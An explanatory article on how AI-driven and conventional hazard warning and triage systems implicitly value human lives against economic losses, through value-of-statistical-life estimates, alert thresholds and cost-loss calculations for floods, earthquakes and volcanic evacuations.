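# How AI hazard alerting and triage systems trade human lives against economic losses

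## What hazard alerting and triage systems decide

A hazard alerting system turns measurements, such as river levels or ground shaking, into a decision about whether to warn people or take some other protective step. A triage system decides the order in which people, places or calls get scarce help. Governments, power companies and technology firms run these systems for floods, earthquakes, fires and medical emergencies. Some use machine learning, while others use a statistical formula or a table that a duty officer reads.

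Protective action costs money. An evacuation closes shops, a power cut that prevents a fire also stops work across a county, and a rescue team sent to one address is unavailable at another. A rule for when to act therefore also determines how much loss its operators will accept to save a life. A system's implied value per life is the sum of money that its rules or decisions treat as equal to one expected death, whether or not anyone chose that sum.

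Expected deaths are the average number of deaths across all possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each. If a flood has a 90% chance of killing nobody, a 9% chance of killing 10 people and a 1% chance of killing 110, the expected number of deaths is (0.09 × 10) + (0.01 × 110) = 2, although none of the three outcomes has two deaths.

### One flood warning, from gauge to street

In *How we forecast floods, issue warnings and assess flood risk*, Natural Resources Wales explains that it starts by measuring river levels at stations across the country and analysing the readings together with weather, storm surge and wave forecasts from the Met Office, the national weather service. The choice of where to put the gauges, made before any readings come in, can favour lives or money. A gauge upstream of a campsite gives people asleep beside the water more time to escape, while one upstream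 of an industrial estate mostly protects stock and machinery.

The forecast is a range of possible river levels, and forecasters have to decide which part of the range to pass on. For England and Wales, the Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, a daily forecast for government and emergency services, presents the "reasonable worst case" instead of the best estimate. The centre accepts that floods will often turn out milder than forecast, tolerating more false alarms (warnings with no harmful event afterwards) to get fewer misses (harmful events with no warning). Better science can reduce both errors, but with a given forecast, an agency can usually reduce one only by increasing the other.

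False alarms and missed floods are both common. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026), in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, estimated how the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings perform on squares 20 kilometres wide over 24-hour windows. Only 44% of the warnings matched a recorded flood, and the warnings caught 22% of the floods in an international disaster database. The implied false alarm rate of 56% is too high, because warnings of floods that no newspaper reported count as false alarms. The comparison also comes from a company with its own model to promote. Even so, people who set flash flood thresholds today cannot assume a nearly perfect forecast.

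When a street floods, somebody has to estimate who is in the houses, how many of them cannot climb the stairs, and what the water will ruin. This means choosing which harms to estimate and from what data. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by European science academies for the European Commission, gives the example of satellite images, which can show how far a flood extends but not how many people it has trapped without safe drinking water. Damaged buildings are easier to see from above than people in danger, so a system that uses whatever data are available may favour property over people without anyone intending it.

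The next step combines the harms into a score. The Flood Forecasting Centre uses a grid of four likelihood levels and four impact levels, with cells coloured from green to red. A single impact level covers danger to life, damaged buildings, blocked roads and lost utilities. The descriptions of "significant" and "severe" impact differ more clearly in property damage than in danger to life. The severe level adds only chemical and utility hazards, such as electrocution, to the danger to life, but it changes the property description from flooding that affects parts of communities to widespread flooding of whole communities. A probable minor flood and a severe flood that is "possible but not expected" are both yellow. The centre advises users to look at the likelihood and impact behind the colour, since each combination may call for a different response.

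The system issues a warning or acts when its score, the predicted probability or severity of a hazard, reaches an alert threshold. A low threshold spares lives but leads to more closed shops and wasted journeys. If a town has three pumps and ten flooding streets, the system ranks the streets instead, and the ranking determines whether a street of bungalows with elderly residents comes before a street of full warehouses.

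At Natural Resources Wales, staff then consider the forecast alongside local knowledge and decide whether to issue a warning. Their discretion and incentives matter most in borderline cases. An officer who expects blame for needless closures will withhold warnings that one who expects blame for drownings would send. In the United States, National Weather Service forecasters judge whether a flash flood may threaten life and can tag the warning if so. The tag automatically activates emergency alerts on mobile phones.

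The last step is the public's response, which depends partly on the message. A Welsh flood alert, the lower level of warning, mainly helps save property by advising farmers to consider moving livestock and equipment. In Scotland, SEPA's *About flood alerts and warnings* labels the top level of warning "Danger to life". The response also depends on whether people have the means to act. Jessop, Aquino and Sharma (2026), in *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks*, cite a poll in which fewer than half of the people warned in low-income and lower-middle-income countries were able to act on the warning, compared with three quarters in upper-middle-income ones. They also describe a flood in Nepal in August 2026, when a glacier collapsed and the torrent outran the warning system. A headmaster, Rajendra Dawadi, received no official alert but evacuated 900 pupils because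 of phone calls from higher up the valley.

### One rescue team, two sites

A hypothetical case shows why a system that ranks outcomes involving both deaths and dollars behaves as if it had an exchange rate between them. Suppose a dispatch system has one rescue team, which can reach only one of two sites. At a riverside house, two people each have a 50% chance of dying unless the team comes, for a total of one expected death. At a warehouse, the team can prevent $20 million of damage. The team succeeds completely at whichever site it reaches, and nothing else differs between the two.

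If the system sends the team to the house, it gives up $20 million to prevent one expected death, so its implied value per life, *v*, is at least $20 million. If it sends the team to the warehouse, *v* is at most $20 million. If the team stays at the station while supervisors debate the choice, both the people and the warehouse are lost.

One decision gives only a bound, but further decisions tighten it. If the same system chooses the house over $20 million of damage and the warehouse over the house once the damage reaches $50 million, *v* lies between those figures. Where the designers wrote down a scoring formula, no such detective work is necessary. Let the score of a site be

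score = *a* × (expected deaths prevented) + *b* × (damage prevented, in millions of dollars).

If a system gives *a* points for a death and *b* points for each million dollars lost, its implied value per life is *a*/*b* million dollars. With 30 points for a death and 2 points for each million dollars, the implied value is $15 million. The house scores 30 and the warehouse scores 40, so the team goes to the warehouse.

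Formulas can be more complex than this. If the hundredth death adds fewer points than the first, the rate changes with the size of the disaster. Under strict priority, any difference in expected deaths outranks any difference in money, so no finite sum matches a death. Such a system would let the warehouse flood to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a single death elsewhere, which implies that *v* is at least $20 trillion.

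A system can also have no stable rate. Suppose that on Monday it protects $10 million of goods from flooding instead of preventing one expected death, and on Tuesday it prevents one expected death instead of protecting $30 million of goods. No single value of *v* fits both decisions. Reversing them would have prevented the same number of expected deaths and saved $20 million more. This is the practical argument for consistency, and it holds even for someone who dislikes putting a price on life.

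Dispatchers often go to the house out of duty, with no sum in mind. The bound still holds, because *v* describes what the system does, not why. A harder problem is that *v* depends on the estimates. If the true figure at the house is two expected deaths and the system estimates one, sending the team to the warehouse means accepting two expected deaths to save $20 million, which values each life at $10 million at most. Underestimating deaths by half has the same effect on this decision as halving the weight on life.

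### Machine learning in public warning in late 2026

Machine learning now does much of the forecasting in this chain, and in a few systems it also triggers the warning. Google runs two of the largest systems. Its river forecasts use two models, one to predict how much water will flow down a river and one to predict which land the water will cover. Hunt (2026) reports in *Ask a Scientist* that the forecasts cover 150 countries where more than 2 billion people live, up to seven days ahead.

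In March 2026 Google added forecasts of flash floods in cities, where river gauges are of little help. It used its language model Gemini to extract 2.6 million past floods from more than 5 million news reports, then trained the forecasting model on them. heise's *Groundsource* reports that in manual checks 60% of the extracted events had exactly the right place and time, and 82% were accurate enough for practical use. According to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*, the model outputs the probability of a flash flood within 24 hours in a square 20 kilometres wide. It does not predict deaths or damage, so whoever acts on the forecast has to estimate them.

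The charity GiveDirectly used Google's flood forecasts to send cash to households in Kogi, Nigeria, before the water rose. Hunt reports that the money helped families evacuate and save their belongings, so one action can protect both lives and property. Other operators are automating more of the steps between forecast and response. In *AI Flood Warning System for Andhra Pradesh Cities*, the news agency IANS (2026) describes an Indian state's platform that identifies likely flood spots ward by ward and issues automated alerts up to six hours ahead, starting in the city of Vijayawada.

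Earthquake warnings have to go out too quickly for a person to approve them, so Google's system sends them automatically. It uses the motion sensors in Android phones. When many stationary phones register a jolt, a server estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and sends alerts if the magnitude is above 4.5. Phones in places where the server predicts at least moderate shaking get a "Take Action" alert, which takes over the screen and sounds an alarm even if the phone is silenced. For weaker shaking, phones get an ordinary notification called "Be Aware". Kerns (2026), in *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*, reports that the service has grown from 98 countries and regions to more than 200 and has delivered over a billion alerts since 2021.

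Engineers set the thresholds beforehand. They face a dilemma, according to Stogaitis (2025) in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, because underestimating an earthquake's magnitude can leave people in danger unwarned, while overestimating it can cause false alarms that erode trust. The worst known error was an underestimate. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system put the first Turkish earthquake of February 2023 at magnitude 4.5 to 4.9, when it was actually 7.8. Google sent 469 Take Action alerts, though 10 million people could have received one. The day's two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. After Google changed the algorithm, a simulation of the same earthquake produced 10 million Take Action alerts.

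The problem has shrunk but remains. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) examines the magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara in April 2025. The first alert went out within six seconds of the rupture, and alerts reached 16 million users. Of the people in the area of weak shaking, 90% lived where a timely alert was available. But about 8 million people were in the zone of moderate shaking, and the Take Action alert covered only 1% of them, 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking had arrived. The server's magnitude estimate had stopped at 6.04, slightly too low, so most of the Take Action zone was out at sea. Most people in the moderate zone had already received a quieter Be Aware notification. The earthquake happened in the daytime, and Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night this notification would not have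 woken most of them. Choosing 90% or 1% as the system's success rate is a judgment about how much the dangerous cases matter.

Generative AI is now used to write and illustrate the warnings themselves. Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, want it to replace alerts like one from a simulated chemical spill that orders residents to "initiate SIP protocols", meaning stay indoors. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, found that most US emergency agencies forbid staff to use such tools and that experts believe many staff use them anyway. After Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, a local emergency manager published an incorrect chatbot-made graphic of dangerous winds on the Alabama coast. These tools don't change the threshold officials set for issuing an alert, but their wording and pictures can affect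 who leaves home.

People still decide where to place the sensors, set the thresholds and weights, and, in most public flood services, approve the warning. The SAPEA review divides the work in roughly the same way, classing early warning as a task that suits AI and moral choices and trade-offs as tasks that do not. This division is difficult to apply because early warning requires an alert threshold, which is itself a trade-off.

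### Rates that someone chose and rates that nobody did

An agency can openly choose the rate at which its system trades lives against economic losses. It might adopt its government's value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If it publishes this figure with the scoring formula, residents who think the figure is too low can challenge it.

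It can also choose a rate and keep it from the public, for instance by buying software whose weights the vendor treats as a trade secret. Sometimes the public does not know that the system exists. EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) describes a fire department that used AI to analyse medical emergency calls for more than two years before the public learned of it. This is not evidence that the department hid a price on life, but callers cannot ask about a system's weights if they do not know the system exists.

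Probably nobody deliberately chose many of the rates at which these systems trade lives against economic losses. The US Geological Survey (USGS), for example, publishes rainfall thresholds for debris flows, the torrents of mud and rock that can follow a wildfire. It estimates the rainfall that would have a 50% likelihood of setting off a debris flow in each small watershed of a burned area, then takes the median. For a statistician, 50% is a natural midpoint. But a county that ordered evacuations at that threshold would be treating a needless evacuation as about as bad as a missed debris flow, a judgment few officials would defend if asked.

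Google's flash flood model has a similar side effect. It covers only places with more than about 100 people per square kilometre. Google discloses this limit and explains that the training data comes from news reports, which are densest in cities. For people in less densely populated areas, the result is the same as if the designers had given their deaths a weight of zero.

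## The value of a statistical life and the dispute over it

An agency that wants to choose its rate openly usually starts from the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Suppose that a town of 100,000 people is considering a flood warning system that would cut each resident's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. On average the system would prevent one death. If each resident would pay $137 for it, the town as a whole would pay 100,000 × $137 = $13.7 million, and that total is the VSL. The sum can also start from a single resident:

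VSL = payment ÷ cut in the risk of death = $137 ÷ 0.00001 = $13.7 million

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the value of a statistical life (VSL) with an example in which payments of $100 imply a VSL of $10 million. It warns that the VSL is not what any person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual. Rescue services sometimes face a choice very close to that one, when they decide how much to spend on saving a particular person.

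### Where the figures come from

Most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages or surveys. In a wage study, economists compare pay in jobs with different death rates, after adjusting for education, experience and other factors that affect pay. If workers who face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers in safer jobs, the VSL is $10 million. W. Kip Viscusi, the economist most closely associated with this method, favours it in *Pricing Lives* (2018) because the workers actually take the risks and are paid for them.

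The method works only if workers know the risks and can turn the job down. A roofer who underestimates the danger, or has no other offer, will accept too little extra pay, and the estimate will be too low. Dangerous jobs are often dirty or exhausting too, so some of the extra pay may be for discomfort rather than risk, which pushes the estimate up. Wage studies also leave out children and retired people, who are often the hardest to get out of a flooded house.

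Surveys can ask anyone about any hazard, but respondents don't spend real money, and many barely distinguish one tiny probability from another. If people offer $100 to cut a risk by 1 in 100,000 and the same $100 to cut it by 2 in 100,000, the first answer gives a VSL of $10 million and the second gives $5 million.

The main US figures are now close together. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million in 2025 prices. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has a central estimate of $14.1 million, also in 2025 prices (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). EPA's guidelines use $7.4 million in 2006 prices, which analysts then raise for inflation and income growth. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, so a dispatch program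 still using it would value a death 36% too low when weighing it against damage in current dollars.

Estimates for disasters vary far more. *Valuing human impact of natural disasters*, a review of 27 studies, found values from $143,000 to $15 million. At the lowest value, the loss of a few cars would count for more than an expected death. The review also found that most of the studies concern high-income countries, while most people who die in disasters live in poorer ones. Designers still have to pick a number. FEMA, the US disaster agency, uses a VSL in its national risk index, and California's power companies have used about $100 million per life.

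### Lives against money

Some critics reject any attempt to value deaths in money. In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue that death and money have no common scale. They also argue that converting deaths into dollars leaves out much of what people care about in a death, such as whether the victim agreed to the risk.

Defenders, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Valuing Life* (2014), reply that the VSL is a price for risk, which people trade against money whenever they choose a cheaper car over a safer one. Ackerman and Heinzerling had already pointed out that agencies then multiply the figure by the number of deaths they expect, and so treat a price for risk as a price for death. Agencies do this, and so does a scoring formula for rescue teams.

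Their argument has less force against an implied value per life, since any choice between two flooding sites sets an upper or lower limit on that value. But the limit does not justify the choice, and someone who thinks lives and money cannot be compared can consistently refuse to let a formula decide. They can ask that a named officer decide and give reasons, although the officer will still have to leave one site unprotected.

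### Income and equity weights

How much people would pay to reduce their risk of death depends on their wealth. If residents of a rich town would each pay $200 for a 1-in-100,000 reduction in that risk, and residents of a poor town would each pay $50, the VSLs are $20 million and $5 million. A flood agency that used these local figures would send its only pump to the rich town unless the poor town had more than four times as many expected deaths.

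US agencies generally use one national figure rather than lower figures for poorer people. Sunstein has defended lower figures for cases where poorer people pay for their own protection, because making someone spend $137 on a safety measure they value at $50 leaves them worse off. This argument rarely applies to emergency systems, because hardly anyone pays for a flood warning or a rescue when they receive it.

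Even with a single VSL, income still affects the result through property, since a rich household has more to lose. Economists' usual repair is equity weighting, which multiplies each person's gains and losses by a weight that falls as income rises. Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, sets out the theory in *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019). A common formula is

weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^η

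where η (eta) expresses how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer. Suppose that average income is $50,000, and that people earn $25,000 in the poor town and $100,000 in the rich one. With η = 1 the weights are 2 and 0.5. The payments of $50 and $200 both become $100, and a life counts the same in either town. With η = 1.4, the value in White House guidance of 2023 that the Trump administration has since revoked, the payments become $132 and $76, so lives in the poor town count for more.

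Income weights can backfire if designers apply them only to damage. If a system uses a VSL of $13.7 million for everybody but counts each dollar of damage in the poor town double, homes there get higher priority for pumps relative to homes in the rich town. Within the poor town, though, one expected death now matches only $6.85 million of damage, so a measure meant to help poor people could save more of their houses but fewer of their lives. Doubling the weight on deaths there as well would restore the local rate of $13.7 million. But if designers apply each town's damage weight to its deaths, a death in the poor town counts four times as much as one in the rich town. A designer cannot combine equal weights on lives, income-weighted damage and the same exchange rate between deaths and damage in every town.

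Adler prefers to drop dollars and compare people's lifetime well-being, with extra weight for the worst off. This avoids the conflict between the weights but requires far more information than a dispatcher is likely to have.

### Age

A single VSL gives the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old the same value. The main alternative is to value years of life. Dividing $14.2 million by 40, roughly the number of years a middle-aged adult has left, gives $355,000 per year. The death of someone with nine years left then counts as $3.2 million, and that of a child with 75 years left as $26.6 million. Sunstein argued in 2004 for counting years, partly because everyone who grows old was once young and would have benefited from the rule then. In a flood, this rule would send the pump away from a street of bungalows with elderly residents, who are also the least able to escape on their own.

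US agencies have tried age adjustments in both directions and dropped them. EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, and agencies have avoided the idea since because of the outcry that followed. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) adopted a VSL of $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult figure. CPSC's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026) cancelled it less than two years later. The higher figure rested on four surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and Orlando, none of which asked about accidents with consumer products. It also meant that the value assigned to a person's safety fell by half on their 18th birthday. Lisa Robinson of Harvard, a co-author of the research behind the figure, had told the commission that the child-to-adult ratio was uncertain.

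The commission had other motives, including bringing its methods into line with the rest of the administration, but its complaint about thin evidence is still fair. Nobody has measured the difference between a child's death and an old person's death well enough to put it in a formula, though that does not show that the two should count equally. As a cautious compromise, HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) recommends that analysts repeat the calculation with a constant value per year of healthy life when a rule mainly affects the very young or the very old. A warning agency could do the same with its threshold and see whether the answer changes.

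### Disasters that kill many people

A VSL gives 100 deaths in one flood the same weight as 100 deaths in separate accidents. Some safety rules give deaths more weight when they happen together. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants have included a criterion that an accident killing ten times as many people should be a hundred times less likely, which gives each death in the larger accident ten times the weight. Taken literally, this makes one accident with 100 deaths as bad as 10,000 accidents with one death each.

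People tend to feel that each life is worth less when a disaster threatens more people. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) describes an experiment in which people said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. These answers imply values of $1,111 and $100 per life, respectively.

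Slovic regards this numbness as a failing and considers two better rules. One counts each life equally, and the other gives each life more weight once further deaths threaten the survival of a whole group. Equal counting seems the safer default for a warning system. A flood that kills half a village also leaves orphans and closes the school, but designers can score those losses separately without giving more weight to every death in a large event.

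### EPA stops pricing deaths from air pollution

In recent decades, most of the benefits of US federal regulations have come from reducing deaths caused by ozone and fine particles (specks of soot and other matter small enough to get deep into the lungs). In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing either pollutant. EPA announced this in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied new pollution limits for gas turbines.

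EPA cited uncertainty, arguing that its earlier analyses had often given the public a "false sense of precision". It objected particularly to a shortcut that multiplies tons of pollution by a national average harm per ton, which ignores that a ton released near a city does more damage than one released in a desert. It also doubted that analysts can quantify the benefits of further cleaning air that already meets the legal standard. Until it trusts the models, EPA will report tons of emissions without putting a dollar value on the health effects.

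Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), two economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, answered within weeks in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. They point out that EPA had published ranges as well as single figures for decades, and that panels of outside scientists had repeatedly reviewed its methods. They add that the legal standard is a policy choice and that the evidence supports continued harm below it. They defend the VSL by citing a 2025 OECD review of 277 studies from 49 countries and the VSL's long use under presidents of both parties. The number of studies makes it hard to call the value of preventing a death unknown, though long use does not prove a figure right.

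Hubbell led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so he is defending his own work. But his and Krupnick's complaint that EPA held benefits to a stricter standard than costs is easy to confirm. EPA could have published a range for deaths, as it did for savings. It did not know how many high-efficiency turbines companies would build under the new rule, so it assumed two to four in each five-year period and published a range of savings.

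The policy has since spread. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes an internal email that called for similar wording in all new clean-air rules. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2026) noted that EPA again put no price on the harm to health when it repealed tighter limits on toxic emissions from coal plants later in 2026. The Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups have asked EPA to reconsider and strengthen the turbine rule. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a correction issued in mid-2026, addressed only technical and typographical errors.

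Economists outside the agency have continued to make these calculations. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that extra air pollution from the repeal of vehicle and power-plant standards will add about $780 billion to the benefits forgone.

### Whether no price means a price of zero

Critics often say that leaving out the dollar value of a life sets that value at zero. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, makes the more careful claim that leaving the values out "promotes a false sense that they are zero". An EPA spokesperson denied even this, telling Axios in *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) that an effect without a dollar value can still count in the agency's decisions.

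The turbine rule supports the critics. EPA's summary shows net savings of $33.8 million to $87.0 million, discounted at 3% a year. The savings come from turbines that burn less fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles. EPA acknowledges this harm but leaves it out of the total, so the value per life in that total is zero. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, has promised to keep considering lives saved when setting pollution limits, but Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution's health impacts dropped from EPA assessments* found no analysis of health benefits in the rule.

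The coal-plant limits are a counterexample, because the missing prices did not count as zero in EPA's decision. According to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*, EPA estimated in 2024 that the limits would cost companies $860 million and bring $430 million in health and climate benefits. It adopted them anyway, either because it thought the unpriced benefits were worth at least another $430 million or because it believed the law required the limits whatever the total. The example also shows that pricing does not always favour protection, since the limits would have failed a cost-benefit test that counted only the priced benefits.

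The claim is therefore true only when officials decide by the total alone. To consider other factors sensibly, they need at least a rough idea of how many deaths are at stake, which a figure in tons of emissions does not give them.

Officials who distrust the health models could still calculate how many deaths would cancel out the turbine savings. At $13.7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's figure in 2024 prices, the answer is about 2.5 to 6.4. If the rule causes more net deaths than that over the turbines' lifetimes, the value of the lives lost exceeds the savings. Judging whether that many deaths is plausible requires much less precision than predicting the number, and a flood agency with poor estimates of deaths could test its own threshold in the same way.

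A similar calculation for the 2024 national limit on fine particles shows what can happen when costs are given in dollars and deaths are not. Robinson reports that EPA expected the limit to prevent at least 2,000 deaths in 2032 alone, at a cost of about $590 million, or at most $295,000 per death. Under the Trump administration, EPA asked an appeals court to strike down the limit, partly because it said the agency had failed to consider costs to business. The court refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). An official who accepted those estimates and dropped the limit to save the money would be valuing each life at no more than $295,000, about a fiftieth of the figure other federal departments use.

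### People already in danger

In the earlier example, the rescue team can go to either a riverside house, where one death is expected, or a warehouse, where $20 million of damage is expected. A scoring formula with a VSL of $14.2 million ranks the warehouse first, so the team goes there.

There is a serious argument for saving the warehouse, though many people would find that monstrous. Before the flood, nobody in a town of 100,000 knows who will be in the house. A rule of always going to the house costs the town $20 million in this case, or $200 per resident, and cuts each resident's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If residents would pay only $137 each for that reduction, then by their own preferences they should choose the rule that saves the warehouse.

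One weakness of the argument is that it assumes the loss is spread evenly. Most of the $20 million falls on the warehouse's owner or its insurer, while the two people in the house bear nearly all the danger. The argument also assumes that residents care only about their own risk, when they may also want to live in a town where people who call for help get it. Neither wage studies nor standard surveys measure that preference.

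The amount people pay to reduce tiny risks also doesn't show how much they value safety when they are in serious danger, such as on the roof of a flooded house. If $137 for a 1-in-100,000 cut in risk were a constant rate, a person facing a 50% chance of death would pay $6.85 million to remove it. Most people don't have that much money, yet many would give everything they own and borrow more.

A sceptic may call sympathy for known victims a bias, but that would not justify ranking two people in a house below the contents of a warehouse. Slovic describes an Israeli study that compared one life with several. People donated much more towards treating a single sick child than towards treating a group of eight who needed the same total sum. A system that copied this tendency would rescue one visible person and let several unseen people die, which no one should want.

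Designers can write the rule long before the emergency, as Google's engineers do for earthquake alerts, so the lack of time matters less than how the risk is spread when the rule takes effect. A threshold for flood warnings usually concerns thousands of people who each face a small risk, and much the same people bear the cost of a false alarm in closed shops and lost wages. Economists measure the VSL in similar situations, so the figure is a reasonable starting point for flood warnings. For sending rescuers to people in known danger, it works better as a minimum. A dispatch rule that accepts one expected death to save $5 million of stock undervalues life even by the VSL, which was built for tiny risks to strangers.

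## How an alert threshold implies a value per life

An agency that accepts a VSL of $13.7 million still has to decide how likely a flood must be before it orders an evacuation. The usual method is the cost-loss rule from weather forecasting, which compares the average cost of acting with the average cost of doing nothing.

Suppose that a town is considering an evacuation. Let *C* be the cost of the evacuation, *D* the property loss that it would prevent if the flood came, *N* the number of deaths that it would prevent, *V* the value per life and *p* the forecast probability of the flood. Evacuating costs *C* whether or not the flood comes. Staying put costs nothing if the river stays within its banks and *D* + *NV* if it does not, so the average cost is *p* × (*D* + *NV*). The town does better to evacuate when

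*p* > *p*\* = *C* ÷ (*D* + *NV*)

The threshold *p*\* is the cost-loss ratio, the cost of protective action divided by the loss that it would prevent. An agency with a VSL can calculate its threshold from this formula. Anyone who knows the threshold and the other three figures can also work backwards to the value per life:

*V* = (*C* ÷ *p*\* − *D*) ÷ *N*

Suppose the evacuation costs $50 million in closed businesses, transport and shelter, and would save 20 lives and $10 million of vehicles and stock.

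| Alert threshold | Evacuations per flood, at the threshold | Cost of those evacuations | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $100 million | $4.5 million |
| 18% | 5.7 | $284 million | $13.7 million |
| 10% | 10 | $500 million | $24.5 million |
| 2.5% | 40 | $2 billion | $99.5 million |

The 10% row shows why the formula works. If the town evacuates ten times on 10% forecasts, it spends $500 million, and one flood comes on average. The evacuation before that flood saves 20 lives and $10 million of property, so the net cost is $490 million, or $24.5 million per life saved.

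In this town, a 50% threshold implies that a life is worth a third of the VSL. To match the VSL, the town has to lower the threshold to about 18% and accept between four and five needless evacuations for each necessary one. A threshold of 2.5% implies about the same value per life as California's power companies have used.

The same threshold can imply very different values per life from town to town. In a second town with the same costs, where an evacuation would save only five lives, a 10% threshold implies $98 million per life. A national agency that evacuates everywhere at 10% therefore spends four times as much to save a life in the second town as in the first, though it may think it is treating all towns alike. To apply a VSL of $13.7 million in both, it would have to wait for a forecast of 64% in the second.

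*D* and *N* count only the losses that the action prevents. *Optimization of Warning Systems based on Economic Criteria* (Ambühl 2008), a study for the Swiss weather service, adds a term to the usual cost-loss table for the damage that remains after a correct warning. If the flood would kill 25 people and five of them would ignore the evacuation order, *N* is 20. Using 25 instead would lower the value per life implied by a 10% threshold from $24.5 million to $19.6 million.

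### When the threshold gives only a bound

If an agency has no written threshold, outsiders can infer its value per life only from its decisions. If the town evacuated on a forecast of 30%, it valued a life at at least $7.8 million. If it stayed put on a forecast of 10% and had no reason to wait for a better one, it valued a life at no more than $24.5 million. A written rule doesn't narrow this range if the forecasts come in coarse bands, with one band averaging 10% and the next 30%.

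At the extremes, a town's evacuation threshold sets only one of the two bounds on its value per life. If the town refuses to evacuate even when a flood is certain, it values a life at $2 million or less. If it evacuates whenever the forecast probability of a flood is above zero, the value has no upper bound, and the town may be giving lives strict priority over economic losses.

A low threshold can reflect valuable property rather than a high value per life. If the evacuation also protected $500 million of property, the town would act at 10% even if it gave lives no weight. Leaving out a benefit makes the estimated value per life too high, because the formula attributes that benefit to the lives saved. If the evacuation would also prevent $100 million worth of injuries, counting them lowers the value implied by a 10% threshold from $24.5 million to $19.5 million. Leaving out a cost, such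 as the trust lost after a false alarm, makes the estimate too low.

The forecasts may be wrong. If floods follow only 5% of the forecasts that give a 10% chance, the town is evacuating at a 5% risk and paying up to $49.5 million per life, although its officials believe the limit is $24.5 million.

Dividing a year's evacuation costs by the number of lives saved does not solve these problems, because most evacuations happen on forecasts above the threshold. If the forecasts behind the town's evacuations average 30%, the town pays an average of $7.8 million per life saved. But it pays $24.5 million per life in the most doubtful cases, and the choice of threshold determines whether it evacuates in those cases.

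### Evacuating Naples, Auckland and L'Aquila

Volcanologists have used the rule to work out when to evacuate a city. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, calculated thresholds for Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, the two volcanoes beside Naples. They derived their value per life from a government programme that offered families €30,000 to move out of the "red zone", the area that the authorities plan to evacuate before an eruption of Vesuvius. The average family had 3.5 people, so the offer came to about €8,600 per person. Marzocchi and Woo put a resident's chance of dying in an eruption over 40 years at about 1%, so the offer implied a value of €860,000 per life. They used €800,000 as the minimum value per life.

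They estimated that a three-month evacuation would cost €8,000 per resident. The main danger is a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash, which would hit only 10% to 20% of the area. Allowing for people who stay behind, they assumed that the evacuation would save one resident in ten if the volcano erupted. Evacuating 100 residents would therefore cost €800,000 and, in an eruption, save ten lives worth €8 million in total, which gives a threshold of 10%.

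Marzocchi and Woo point out that a scientist would consider 10% a low level of confidence, while a resident may find even a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow intolerable.

Nobody knows where the next vent at Campi Flegrei will open, so the analysis divides the area into squares a kilometre wide. A flow that reached a square would kill nearly everyone there, so evacuating the square beforehand would save nearly all its residents. With the same value per life, the threshold for evacuating a square therefore falls to 1%.

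These results depend heavily on the value of €800,000 per life, which is weakly supported. Moving a family away also spares the state the cost of evacuating it later, so part of the €30,000 may have paid for avoiding that cost rather than for safety. A value per life ten times as high, still below current US figures, would cut the thresholds to 1% and 0.1%.

It could also change who the plan covers. Marzocchi and Woo conclude that costs and benefits do not justify including the outer "yellow zone" around Vesuvius, which only an unusually large eruption would reach. Even when an eruption is certain, the probability of one that large is only about 10%. Suppose evacuating the zone before such an eruption would save one resident in 20. At €800,000 per life, the threshold is a 20% probability of a large eruption, which the forecast can never reach. At €8 million it is 2%, and the authorities should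 evacuate the zone once the probability of any eruption passes 20%.

*Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* repeats the calculation for the volcanic field under Auckland, New Zealand. For a three-month evacuation, the threshold is 0.8% with a VSL of NZ$4.46 million and 2.0% with one of NZ$1.8 million, which is 25 times the country's output per person. For a one-month evacuation, the thresholds fall to 0.3% and 0.7%. The length of the evacuation therefore affects the threshold slightly more than the choice between the two VSLs does.

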